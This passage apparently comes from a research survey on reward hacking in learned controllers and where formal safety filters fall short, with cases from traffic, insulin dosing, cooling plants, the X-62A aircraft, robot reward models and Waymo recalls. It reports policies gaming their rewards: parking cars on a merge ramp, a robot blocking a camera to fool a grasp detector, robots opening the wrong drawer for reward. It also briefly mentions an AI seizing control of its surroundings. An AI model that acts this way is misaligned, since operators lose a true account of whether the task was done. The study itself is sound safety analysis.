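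Riverraid is another example, although Pan and colleagues do not count it among the five. They rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting. Some policies exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, so it survived without doing anything. A rule against crashing would also have allowed this.

This classification depends on what counts as obvious. Someone who had seen the parked cars could forbid cars from stopping on the ramp for more than a minute, and a filter could enforce that rule if the traffic always left room to merge. But the engineer would have to anticipate the hack, and would need another rule for cars that creep forward at walking pace.

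### Two versions of the insulin task

The insulin simulator shows how much the outcome depends on which quantity the proxy leaves out. Every five minutes, the policy reads a noisy glucose monitor and chooses a dose. Pan and colleagues' proxy measures the risk of dangerously low blood glucose but leaves out cost, while the true reward is what the treatment costs a patient with little money, including hospital visits. Larger policies reduced the risk but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. At those prices, the treatment still cost more overall.

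A filter on blood glucose has nothing to correct in that version, because the policy keeps the patient healthier than the true reward requires.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the goals reversed. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The trained policy gave too little insulin and left glucose far outside the healthy range. Its true reward was about −599,000, compared with −72,600 for their baseline policy and −43,400 for a policy trained on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill also use this version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Both groups test ways to reduce the damage by changing how the policy or the reward is trained.

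A proved limit on glucose would make a large difference here, because it would protect the quantity that the proxy neglects. The limit would have to apply to glucose itself. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy can give doses only slightly smaller than the baseline's and still produce very different glucose levels, because the small differences add up over time. A filter that checked whether each dose looked normal could miss this.

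Proving such a limit would take some work because insulin lowers blood glucose, and the controller can't take back a dose or offset it with more insulin. The filter would therefore have to refuse some doses well before glucose became dangerously low. It would also need bounds on meal size and the monitor's error. Even then, a policy rewarded for saving insulin would tend to hold the patient's glucose near the upper limit, so some of the loss would remain if the middle of the range is healthier.

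Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. This objection is weaker for glucose than for traffic, because doctors already have a healthy range for glucose, while nobody has an agreed list of all the ways a car must not affect other people's journeys.

### The missing experiment

Each of these studies varies only one half of the controller. Hunt and colleagues switched the safety filter on and off but used a single reward in each task. Pan and colleagues varied the reward but had no safety filter. No known experiment varies both the quality of the proxy reward and the presence of a safety filter in the same task.

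*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests a setup fairly close to this one. Its agent plays a version of the game Snake and tries to cut off an opposing snake, which means moving dangerously close to it. Some agents trained with a shield and some without. Each then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

With the shield on during play, all the agents did about equally well and never lost through a collision. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one did best, beating even agents that had been penalized 100 points in training for every action the shield blocked. The agents trained with a shield apparently never learned to avoid collisions on their own, which is a reason to keep a shield running after training. But the experiment did not compare a faithful reward with a faulty one, so it can't show how much reward hacking the shield removed.

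The merging task would suit the full experiment. Researchers could train cars on either commute time or average speed, with or without a collision filter, and report collisions and commute times for all four combinations. The theory predicts that a permissive filter would prevent the collisions under both rewards, but that large policies trained on average speed would park the cars with or without it. On pointmesses, however, the filter should remove most of the loss from the faulty reward. Singha suggests combining a method for uncertain rewards with constrained learning to protect against both kinds of failure, which would also be worth testing.

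### Cooling plants

Machines in use are harder to learn from, because their operators rarely publish a true reward to compare with the proxy. Control of large cooling systems is one of the better documented cases. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provides building management systems. One site was a university campus, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

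At both sites, the controller ran a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air in the buildings. Every five minutes, it read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and chose 12 settings, including which machines to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

A plant uses the least energy when it is off, so this reward does not account for cooling, and the limits have to require it. The evidence behind the two kinds of limits used differs a great deal.

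At each step, the program draws 100,000 candidate actions whose settings are all within the permitted range and chooses only among those, so it can never send a setting outside that range, whatever its neural networks predict.

The other limits apply to future sensor readings. The program has a group of neural networks that predict energy use and 24 constrained readings for each candidate action. It rejects the action if

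predicted reading + α × disagreement between the networks > limit

For example, suppose the limit on a water temperature is 7.5 °C, the average prediction is 7.0 °C, the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and α is 2. The average plus α times the standard deviation is 7.6 °C, so the program rejects the action, although the average prediction is within the limit. From the actions that remain, it usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty, and occasionally tries another to gather data. It retrains the networks every day.

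This part of the system resembles a safety filter, but no proof supports it. Luo and colleagues write that they could not guarantee a hard constraint on future observations and found it very hard to get specific penalty values for a soft one. They designed the controller to respect the limits if its predictions were correct, and adjusted it by hand when necessary. Small violations were acceptable. As another engineered safeguard, the building's own management system checked each action for safety and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

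To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one, so that both faced similar weather. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other, and the researchers report that the system's constraints were satisfied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

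The survey is stricter about an earlier case, the cooling of Google's data centres. It does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was not an ordinary predictive one. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one used in those data centres.

The published savings measure the reward itself, so they can't show whether the reward was a good one. The limits on sensor readings probably rule out the crudest hack, which is shutting the plant down on a hot day. But if a room or a comfort problem affects none of the constrained readings, the reward favors neglecting it whenever that saves energy. The cooling system is closer to the second insulin task than to the parked car, because its reward counts a cost and the limits protect much of what the cost leaves out.

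### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A, usually called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the flight behaviour of other aircraft. The US Air Force uses it to test new flight controllers. Learned agents have flown it, and it has also flown with a formal safety filter, but published accounts describe these as separate projects.

| Project | Who gave the commands | Formal filter | Tested in |
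|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution | learned agents | none described | flight |
| Guardrails | a human pilot | yes | flight |
| Collision-avoidance study of 2024 | a learned controller | yes | simulation |

Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, uses dogfights to build trust in autonomous aircraft. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that the programme's developers loaded an agent onto the VISTA aircraft, and that the agent controlled it on several flights against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the team took less than six months to get one new type of neural network flying the aircraft.

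According to the same paper, VISTA leaves out real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air combat. The flights show that a learned policy can control a fighter aircraft. But these accounts describe neither a reward nor a proved envelope for the agents, so an outsider has almost no way to judge whether the policy exploited its reward.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a filter that keeps an aircraft within limits on its altitude, the g-forces of its turns, and the area where it may fly. Like the backup-based filters described earlier, it simulates an escape manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and checks that the manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in a small safe set.

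The theorem behind the method shows that, from any state that passes this check, the backup keeps the aircraft within the limits from then on. It assumes that the equations of motion are correct and that the backup keeps the aircraft in the small set.

Near the edge of the envelope, the filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

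When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control, while at λ = 1 the backup has full control. If the pilot asks for 8 g, the backup asks for 1 g, and λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives a command for 6.25 g. Because the mixing starts before the aircraft reaches a limit, the filter changes some commands that would have been safe, so it is not a perfect filter in the sense of Oh and colleagues. However, the pilot gets a smooth correction instead of abruptly losing control to the backup.

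The researchers tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits, and the filter prevented it every time. As far as the researchers know, this was the first use of a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Success in all 14 scenarios is good evidence that the model was accurate enough for those manoeuvres, but weaker evidence that the filter would work with a learned agent, which could hold the aircraft against a limit for hours or try combinations of commands that no pilot would think of.

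One simulation tested a system closer to the complete design. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a formal filter over a neural network that had learned to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The filter had to steer the simulated VISTA aircraft away when it was heading towards another aircraft. The researchers derived the filter from a simple model of flight and tested it on a more detailed one built from flight-test data. The guarantee covers only the simple model, so the run on the detailed model isn't part of the proof.

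The task in that simulation also gives the learned controller little opportunity to exploit flaws in its reward. Altitude, heading and speed are exactly what the designers want it to hold, and instruments measure all three directly. A reward for winning a dogfight would be much harder to write.

In one plan for real flights with a filtered neural network, engineers still add several safeguards beyond the proof. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a test in which the network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The filter is meant to prevent a collision, and a human safety pilot watches and can take control at any moment. A fixed band of altitudes keeps the aircraft away from the ground. The testers plan every scenario, script some of them, and try them all in simulation first. No opponent interferes, and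 the lead aircraft manoeuvres within reasonable limits.

These precautions make the proof's assumptions more likely to hold during the test. They also give the network few chances to find an unexpected way of earning its reward, so a clean result would be much better evidence about the filter than about the reward.

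## Collecting the task reward without doing the task

Engineers can measure a cooling plant's energy use with a meter, but no meter records whether a robot has put the right lid on the right pot, so they score such jobs with a formula, a camera or a trained model. With any of these, a robot can get a high reward without doing the job, while staying within every safety limit.

### Payments for progress

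An untrained machine learns very little from a reward that comes only at the end of a job, because it almost never finishes. Engineers therefore add progress terms, small rewards for steps that usually lead towards the goal. These go wrong when the machine can earn the same reward again and again. Skalse and colleagues cite an old example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The office robot that dumps its dust and picks it up again earns repeated rewards in the same way.

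Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for every metre it moves closer to its destination and loses nothing for moving away. It can earn two points a lap by driving two metres forward and two metres back, until its battery runs out. If it also loses a point for every metre it moves away, each lap adds up to zero.

Potential-based shaping generalises this repair. The designer gives every state a progress value Φ, and each step earns γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Over an endless run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving a total of −Φ(starting state). This total is the same for every policy, so the progress term can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

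Some recent systems reward the level of progress instead of the change in it. For *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that estimates a robot's progress from video. They tried potential-based shaping but found that rewarding the estimate itself was sufficient. In other set-ups, rewarding the level can favour a robot that never finishes. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps but ends early on success, and the robot is 90 percent done after 20 steps. If it holds still, it earns 0.9 points for each of the remaining 80 steps, or 72 points. If it finishes on the next step, it earns 1 point and the episode ends. Subtracting 1 point per step reverses this, because holding still then loses 8 points and finishing loses none. But the program now has to recognise success to end the episode.

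*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes methods in which a language model reads a description of the task and writes a program that computes the reward. The program can have the same faults as one written by a person. For a robot that slides a puck to a target, an obvious program returns minus the puck's distance from the target in metres, with a small penalty for effort. If the puck counts as delivered within 5 centimetres, leaving it at 6 centimetres instead of 4 lowers the reward by only 0.02 per step, and the smaller effort penalty may more than make up for that. Researchers can let the language model revise its code after seeing the results of training. This should help if the results include an independent measure of success, but if they contain only the reward, a robot that earns a high reward without doing the task will look successful.

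### Success detectors

A success detector classifies camera images as success or failure. If it misses a real success, learning slows down. Even a detector that is usually right can be a bad reward, because when it labels a failure as a success, the learner receives the full reward and training makes that failure more common.

In an early example, which Skalse and colleagues also mention, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It instead placed itself between the camera and the object so that the reward model wrongly rewarded it, which a robot can do without touching anything.

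Gumbsch and colleagues measured the problem in a current vision-language model, which takes both images and text. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a can and put it in its place. The researchers cut successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments and asked the model whether the robot had finished. It correctly labelled every real success, but it also labelled 26.1 percent of the clips in which the robot had not finished as successes. In pick-and-place tasks like this one, it often reported success as soon as the robot picked the object up.

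In another simulated task, nut assembly, the researchers trained a policy entirely on the detector's answers. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) reports that its yes-or-no judge also overpredicted success, so it counts an attempt as successful only when the judge gives "yes" a probability above 80 percent.

### Models that grade a whole attempt

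A robot can learn more from a graded score than from a yes-or-no one. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model scored the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and the researchers compared its scores with labels that people had checked. The average error was 0.81 points for GPT-5 and 0.67 for the best model, which the researchers had trained for this purpose. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

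They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Average scoring error | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| A person | – | 75% | 90% |

A low success rate can mean that the robot exploited the reward or that the reward was too noisy to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing each model's estimate of progress with the robot's actual progress. They trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, with a model's estimates as the only reward. Robots trained on GPT-5's estimates succeeded at least half the time on 7 tasks, and those trained on Gemini's did so on 5. When these robots failed,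 the estimated progress was usually high, which indicates reward hacking. Robots trained on the researchers' own model succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, and their failures more often came with low estimated progress.

All the models missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave moderate scores to scenes that merely looked close to finished, such as a gripper lined up with an object it had not grasped. When the researchers trained a version of their model only on expert demonstrations, reward hacking increased substantially. That version had seen few convincing failures, so it overrated states that looked close to the goal.

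The wording of the instruction also affects the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept each robot video fixed and reworded the task without changing its meaning. In one example, the same attempt at putting a radish in a bowl scored 1 under one wording and 5 under another. The largest rewordings turned a description of the action into a description of the goal, or the reverse. Across about nine wordings per video, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both failing and passing scores to 61 percent of the videos, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16 percent, and the smaller RoboReward model to 9 percent. A single rewording changed Flash-Lite's verdict in 26 percent of cases.

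A robot can't choose the wording of its instructions, so this is not reward hacking in itself. But the designer usually fixes one wording before training, and the robot then has thousands of attempts to find behaviour that the model overrates under that wording.

Other systems ask a model which of two attempts is better and fit a reward to the answers. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) warns that the model can hallucinate these preferences, and that errors in the fitted reward carry over into the policy.

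### The wrong drawer

Reward hacking can increase even while the robot gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a robot policy that sometimes opened the middle drawer of a cabinet, as instructed, and sometimes opened the upper one. They trained it further in simulation with Robometer, a learned model that scores robot videos. For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. They then tested the policies on a real arm without further training.

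| | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

In simulation, Robometer scored attempts that opened the wrong drawer slightly below successes but far above the robot's average attempt. The average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 over all attempts. These figures imply an average of about 0.18 for the other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little.

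A standard formula shows why that is enough. Suppose training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the initial policy. In theory, the best policy multiplies the initial frequency of each attempt with score r by e^(r/β), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. With 1/β = 1.5 and every attempt given its group's average score, successes rise from 17 to 26 percent, wrong-drawer attempts rise from 14 to 21 percent, and other failures fall from 69 to 53 percent. The model is rough, because real training also creates new behaviour, but it correctly predicts that both successes and wrong-drawer attempts increase.

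The usual accuracy check would have missed the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 percent, close to chance, but these made up only about a sixth of all failures, so the overall figure stayed high. Lee and colleagues had found that more accurate reward models produced better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83, and recommended accuracy on recorded attempts as a guide. That finding is compatible with this one, since success did rise under Robometer, but average accuracy doesn't show which failures will become more common during training.

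Robometer's published training method includes a penalty for each step and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. This discourages a robot from waiting just short of the goal. However, Luo, Xu and colleagues found that the 0.6 threshold accepted 89 percent of wrong-drawer attempts and only 73 percent of real successes. Training with this method made both wrong-drawer attempts and real successes more frequent.

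### Facts missing from the proof

A collision filter lets these failures through because its proof has no variable for whether the gripper is holding the can, which drawer the instruction referred to or what the camera shows. It lets the office robot dump its dust for the same reason.

An engineer could add some of these facts, but writing a useful rule is hard. To prevent the camera trick, the specification could keep the gripper out of the space between the camera and the object. But the robot may have to pass through that space to grasp the object. The rule would then need an exception for genuine grasps, which the detector was already supposed to recognise. To forbid opening the wrong drawer, the filter would have to identify which drawer the instruction names, and Robometer failed to do this. When Luo, Xu and colleagues changed the instruction to the upper drawer, it still gave higher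 scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### A machine at rest

A machine can also fail at its task by stopping, and most safety specifications allow it to. If a run violates a safety property, for example through a collision, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the good event may still happen later. If the requirement is that the robot eventually cleans the floor, a robot that has sat on its charger for a week has not yet violated it.

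If the robot only has to clean the floor eventually, it can still do so after any single pause, so a safety filter has no basis for rejecting one. "The floor is clean by six o'clock" is a safety property, because at six the robot has either met the deadline or failed. A filter could enforce the deadline by making the robot start while there was still time to finish, but the proof would then need a model of the dust and of how fast the robot removes it.

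Without such a deadline, standing still is usually the safest choice, since a machine at rest needs no room to stop. Aircraft are an exception because most have to keep moving to stay in the air.

### Freezing and deadlock

A filter can also stop a machine that has a good reward. Suppose a robot wants to pass a person in a corridor four metres wide. The proof assumes the person could walk in any direction at up to 1.4 m/s. After a second and a half, someone who started in the middle could be anywhere across the corridor. If the robot needs three seconds to get past, it can't prove that any route is safe, so it waits. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The person would probably step aside, and a proof that assumed so would let the robot move, but the guarantee would then depend on people making room.

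A robot can also get stuck even when there is a safe way round. Suppose its goal is three metres behind the front of a wide, flat cabinet. The robot starts one metre in front of the cabinet and 40 centimetres to the left of the point directly opposite the goal. Its controller steers it straight towards the goal at a speed in metres per second equal to half the remaining distance in metres. Initially, this is 2 m/s towards the cabinet and 0.2 m/s to the right.

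The filter uses a barrier function h equal to the gap, with γ = 1 per second. It therefore limits the speed towards the cabinet to 1 m/s when the gap is one metre, 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre, and so on. It doesn't limit the sideways speed, because that doesn't affect the gap.

| Time (s) | Gap to the cabinet (cm) | Distance left of the point opposite the goal (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
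| 2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | under 0.01 | 0.3 |

The robot avoids touching the cabinet but never reaches the goal. It stops directly opposite the goal, where the controller commands only forward motion and the filter removes all of it. If someone pushes the robot 20 centimetres to one side, it slides back, which makes this point an unwanted stable equilibrium. The robot can also stop in front of a round pillar with the goal on the far side, but there a slight push to one side creates a deviation that grows until the robot goes around the pillar.

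This deadlock does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues on filtered environments, because the controller in the example was designed without the filter and never learns. A policy trained with the filter and rewarded for arriving could learn to drive around the cabinet, although training might also converge on a poor policy first.

### Finding the cause of a stall

When a machine stops, an engineer can start by checking its log. If the policy keeps proposing to move and the filter keeps blocking it, the reward is probably not the cause. If the policy itself proposes to stop, the reward may favour stopping, as it does for the merging car that parks on the ramp. But a policy trained with a strict filter may instead have learned that trying to move is useless. To tell these cases apart, the engineer can search a simulation for a route to the goal that the filter allows.

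| Result of the search | Likely cause of the stall |
|---|---|
| No permitted route exists | The filter or the safety specification |
| A permitted route exists but earns less task reward than stopping | The task reward |
| A permitted route exists and earns more task reward than stopping | The policy, which has not learned to use it |

The two problems need different fixes. If the filter has closed a corridor, a better reward will not get the robot through it. In the cabinet example, the engineer could keep both the filter and the goal and give the robot a planner that finds a way around. Making the filter more permissive will not get a car to move if it gets more reward for parking.

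### Are these failures harmless?

A defender of the two-part design can reply that these failures are preferable to collisions. A robot that recycles its dust or stops in front of a cabinet injures nobody. The owner sees the dirty floor in the morning, someone corrects the reward, and the robot tries again the next night. A collision may not allow a second attempt, so it makes sense to put the effort of a proof into preventing collisions.

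This is largely right for the office robot, but someone has to be watching to notice a failure. A person watching the drawer robot would see at once that it had opened the wrong drawer. However, each training run in Luo, Xu and colleagues' study involved 5,040 attempts, and a learned reward is meant to save people from watching them. The reward and the success rate, which an engineer would normally check, both went up.

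Correcting the reward can take little work once someone knows it needs correcting. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the detector's instructions using three demonstrations. In the can task, this removed all the false successes in those demonstrations, but the detector then missed 31 percent of the real successes.

The reply is much weaker when the task itself protects someone. The most immediate danger of an insulin pump is an overdose, so an engineer might prove that the pump never causes dangerously low blood glucose. A pump that delivers nothing satisfies that constraint, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within a day without insulin. Adding an upper limit on glucose would help, but it would make part of the treatment a safety requirement, so switching the pump off would no longer be a safe fallback.

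A search drone looking for a missing swimmer could have a similar problem if it earns reward for every image of open water. It could photograph the same calm bay all afternoon while respecting its altitude limits and no-fly zones. The rescue team might discover the mistake that evening and correct the reward in minutes, but the drone would already have lost an afternoon of searching for the swimmer.

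On a road, even stopping can cause a crash. Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart. The car in front has a proof that it can always stop before hitting anything ahead, and it brakes unnecessarily at 8 m/s², stopping after 56 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so that car needs 120 metres to stop. It has only 86 metres and hits the car in front, even though the front car's stopping condition held throughout. To rule this out, the engineer would have to add the car behind to the model and recompute the envelope, and the filter could then no longer always rely on full braking as an escape.

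## Harm that the safety specification does not list

The safety model left out the driver behind the braking car, and such models leave out many other things that people value. For example, the office robot's reward is based on dust and its specification covers collisions, but neither includes noise, the electricity bill or the varnish on the parquet.

Training gives zero weight to any quantity missing from both the reward and the safety specification. For example, it favours harder scrubbing that picks up even one more gram of dust, no matter how much varnish the scrubbing removes. Training creates no incentive to change quantities unconnected with the reward, such as the colour of the walls. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values.

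### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a formal version of this warning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's true utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches zero, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

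The designer gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest value, or raises it without limit if the proxy has no upper bound.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If the varnish could still get worse, the robot could sacrifice a little more of it, use the freed resources to collect more dust, and score higher, so the state would not be final. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm and any weighting of the attributes in the proxy.

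Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the lowest values may be intolerable. For every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worth less than u. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can reach its maximum while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

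Two of the model's assumptions are strong for a robot. A vacuum cleaner can't sacrifice everything its owner values to collect more dust, and in practice training seldom reaches the highest possible score. A small, weak machine also can't lower most attributes very far. The theorem therefore applies best to capable machines that affect many things at once.

### One attribute under a limit

In this model, a safety limit raises the lowest possible value of one attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not study that case separately, but their argument for Theorem 1 works for any set of lowest values.

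Suppose the office robot's owner cares about dust removal, the clearance the robot leaves around people and furniture, and the condition of the floor. Each attribute has a level, and the three levels can add up to at most 12 because careful driving and gentle brushing take time and energy away from collecting dust. The owner's loss from an attribute at level s is 2⁴⁻ˢ points, which is 1 point at level 4 and doubles each time the level drops by one. The reward depends only on dust removal, so the robot raises that level by lowering the other two equally, though neither can fall below 0.

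| | Dust removal | Clearance | Floor | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Early in training | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Later, no limit | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8.1 |
| End, no limit | 12 | 0 | 0 | 32.0 |
| End, clearance at least 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 17.1 |

The limit keeps clearance at 4, and the final loss falls from 32 to 17.1. The lowest loss the robot could reach within the limit is 3, so the limit removes about 52 percent of the avoidable loss. The floor ends up at 0 with or without the limit.

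The limit also changes what the robot sacrifices to raise its dust score. Without the limit, the robot reaches a score of 8 by sacrificing both clearance and floor condition, and the owner's loss is 8.1. With the limit, it can get past a score of 4 only by sacrificing floor condition, and the loss at a score of 8 is 17.1. A designer who trained the robot to a target score of 8 would therefore get a worse overall result with the limit, at least for these loss values.

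Suppose the floor attribute can fall to −4, because the robot can ruin the wood under the varnish. The final loss is about 272 without the limit and 257 with it, so the limit removes less than 6 percent of the avoidable loss. A second limit, on the floor, would solve the problem in this example. But owners care about more than the three attributes in the example, and Theorem 2 applies even if only one unprotected attribute can fall far enough.

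Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot kept every missing attribute constant and the proxy weighted the others correctly, every increase in the proxy would be a real improvement. They acknowledge that this is hard to require when the missing attributes are numerous and unknown.

### Objects and people near the machine

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car pulling over in an alley in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen if the pole stood in the car's path and within the road, the map showed no hard edge around it, nothing else nearby would make the car steer away, and the perception system had given the pole a low damage score. The report does not define this score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. It also doesn't mention a formal proof,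 but a certified filter would also miss the pole if it received only objects with high scores. Similarly, a robot whose safety proof covers only people and furniture could still drag a laptop off a desk by its cable.

A machine can also endanger or frighten people without touching them. In the United States, drivers generally have to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights. In 2025, Waymo cars in Texas and Georgia stopped for such buses but drove on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports the company's explanation that its engineers had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, and that the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as obstructing it. Waymo said the systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked throughout.

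NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites a letter from the Austin school district about one car that passed a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. Nobody was hurt when the cars passed stopped buses, so a specification that forbade only collisions would have counted all of those trips as safe.

The braking guard permits something similar indoors. With a top speed of 3 m/s and braking of 4 m/s², the robot may drive at full speed towards a stationary person until it is about 1.13 metres away. Without braking, it would reach them in less than 0.4 seconds. The proof guarantees that it will stop in time, but the person doesn't know that and may jump back into a desk.

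### Wear, energy and costs elsewhere

A proof can fully cover one property of a machine without covering its other physical properties. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. A proof can show that the sum is right for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Extending the proof to timing, power consumption or heat tolerance would require additions to both the requirements and the model.

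A modest target doesn't necessarily prevent wear. Suppose a controller earns −(v − 7)² for keeping the temperature v of cooling water near 7 °C. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, splits the expected value of a reward like this into two parts:

expected reward = −variance of v − (average of v − 7)²

Once the average temperature is exactly 7 °C, only a lower variance can raise the reward. Cutting the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1 °C raises it by 0.08 per step. If the controller does this by switching compressors on and off fifty more times a day, the reward still rises, but the compressors wear out sooner. The essay's concern is a powerful AI seizing control of its surroundings to reduce uncertainty, but the same arithmetic applies to a controller that only operates a valve.

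Machines can also move harm to a place where nobody measures it, as in the traffic task where cars improved speeds near the merge by shifting congestion elsewhere. Safety limits, too, cover only certain areas. Warehouse robots that are proven never to block the marked aisles can still leave pallets in front of the loading bay, so that lorry drivers have to wait. A stricter limit on the aisles would then lead the robots to leave more pallets there.

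### Damage that builds up

Some harm consists of many steps that are each harmless. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that for AI agents in general, seemingly safe operations can combine in harmful ways. The insulin policies that gave slightly too little at each dose affected a patient's glucose in this way, because the small shortfalls added up.

Suppose the office robot's floor has 60 micrometres of varnish and the specification allows each cleaning pass to remove at most 0.1 micrometres. At that limit, one pass a night would reach bare wood in 600 nights. The reward increases with every gram of dust collected, and a second, third and fourth pass each pick up a little more. Four passes a night would wear through the varnish in 150 nights, and the filter would approve all 600 passes because each one is within the limit.

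An engineer could instead require that at least 20 micrometres of varnish always remain. This is an ordinary safety property, but to enforce it, the model must include the varnish's thickness and the robot must be able to measure or estimate it. After 100 nights at four passes a night, the filter would have to stop the robot from brushing until somebody revarnished the floor.

### Specifications that grow by incident

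Engineers can reply that no specification starts out complete or needs to. Someone notices a harm, investigators find the cause, and the next version of the specification forbids that cause. Much of aviation and industrial safety developed this way. After an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia in 1974, US regulators required ground proximity warnings on large passenger aircraft. After a chemical plant released dioxin over Seveso, Italy, in 1976, the European Community adopted the Seveso Directive on major industrial hazards.

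US regulators largely rely on this process for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle systems in advance but investigates incidents (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn about much worse outcomes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), but they acknowledge that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

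Krentsel and colleagues propose a version of this process for software that AI agents write. After a failure, the team preserves the evidence, decides whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the model of the environment or the tests, and revises whatever was wrong. It then repeats the verification and releases the revised software gradually, with limits on how many users it can affect.

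The utility pole crash shows how quickly this can work. Waymo began its analysis the next day, and 16 days after the crash all 672 affected cars had new software and maps. The damage was minor and obvious, and Waymo owned every car and could update them remotely.

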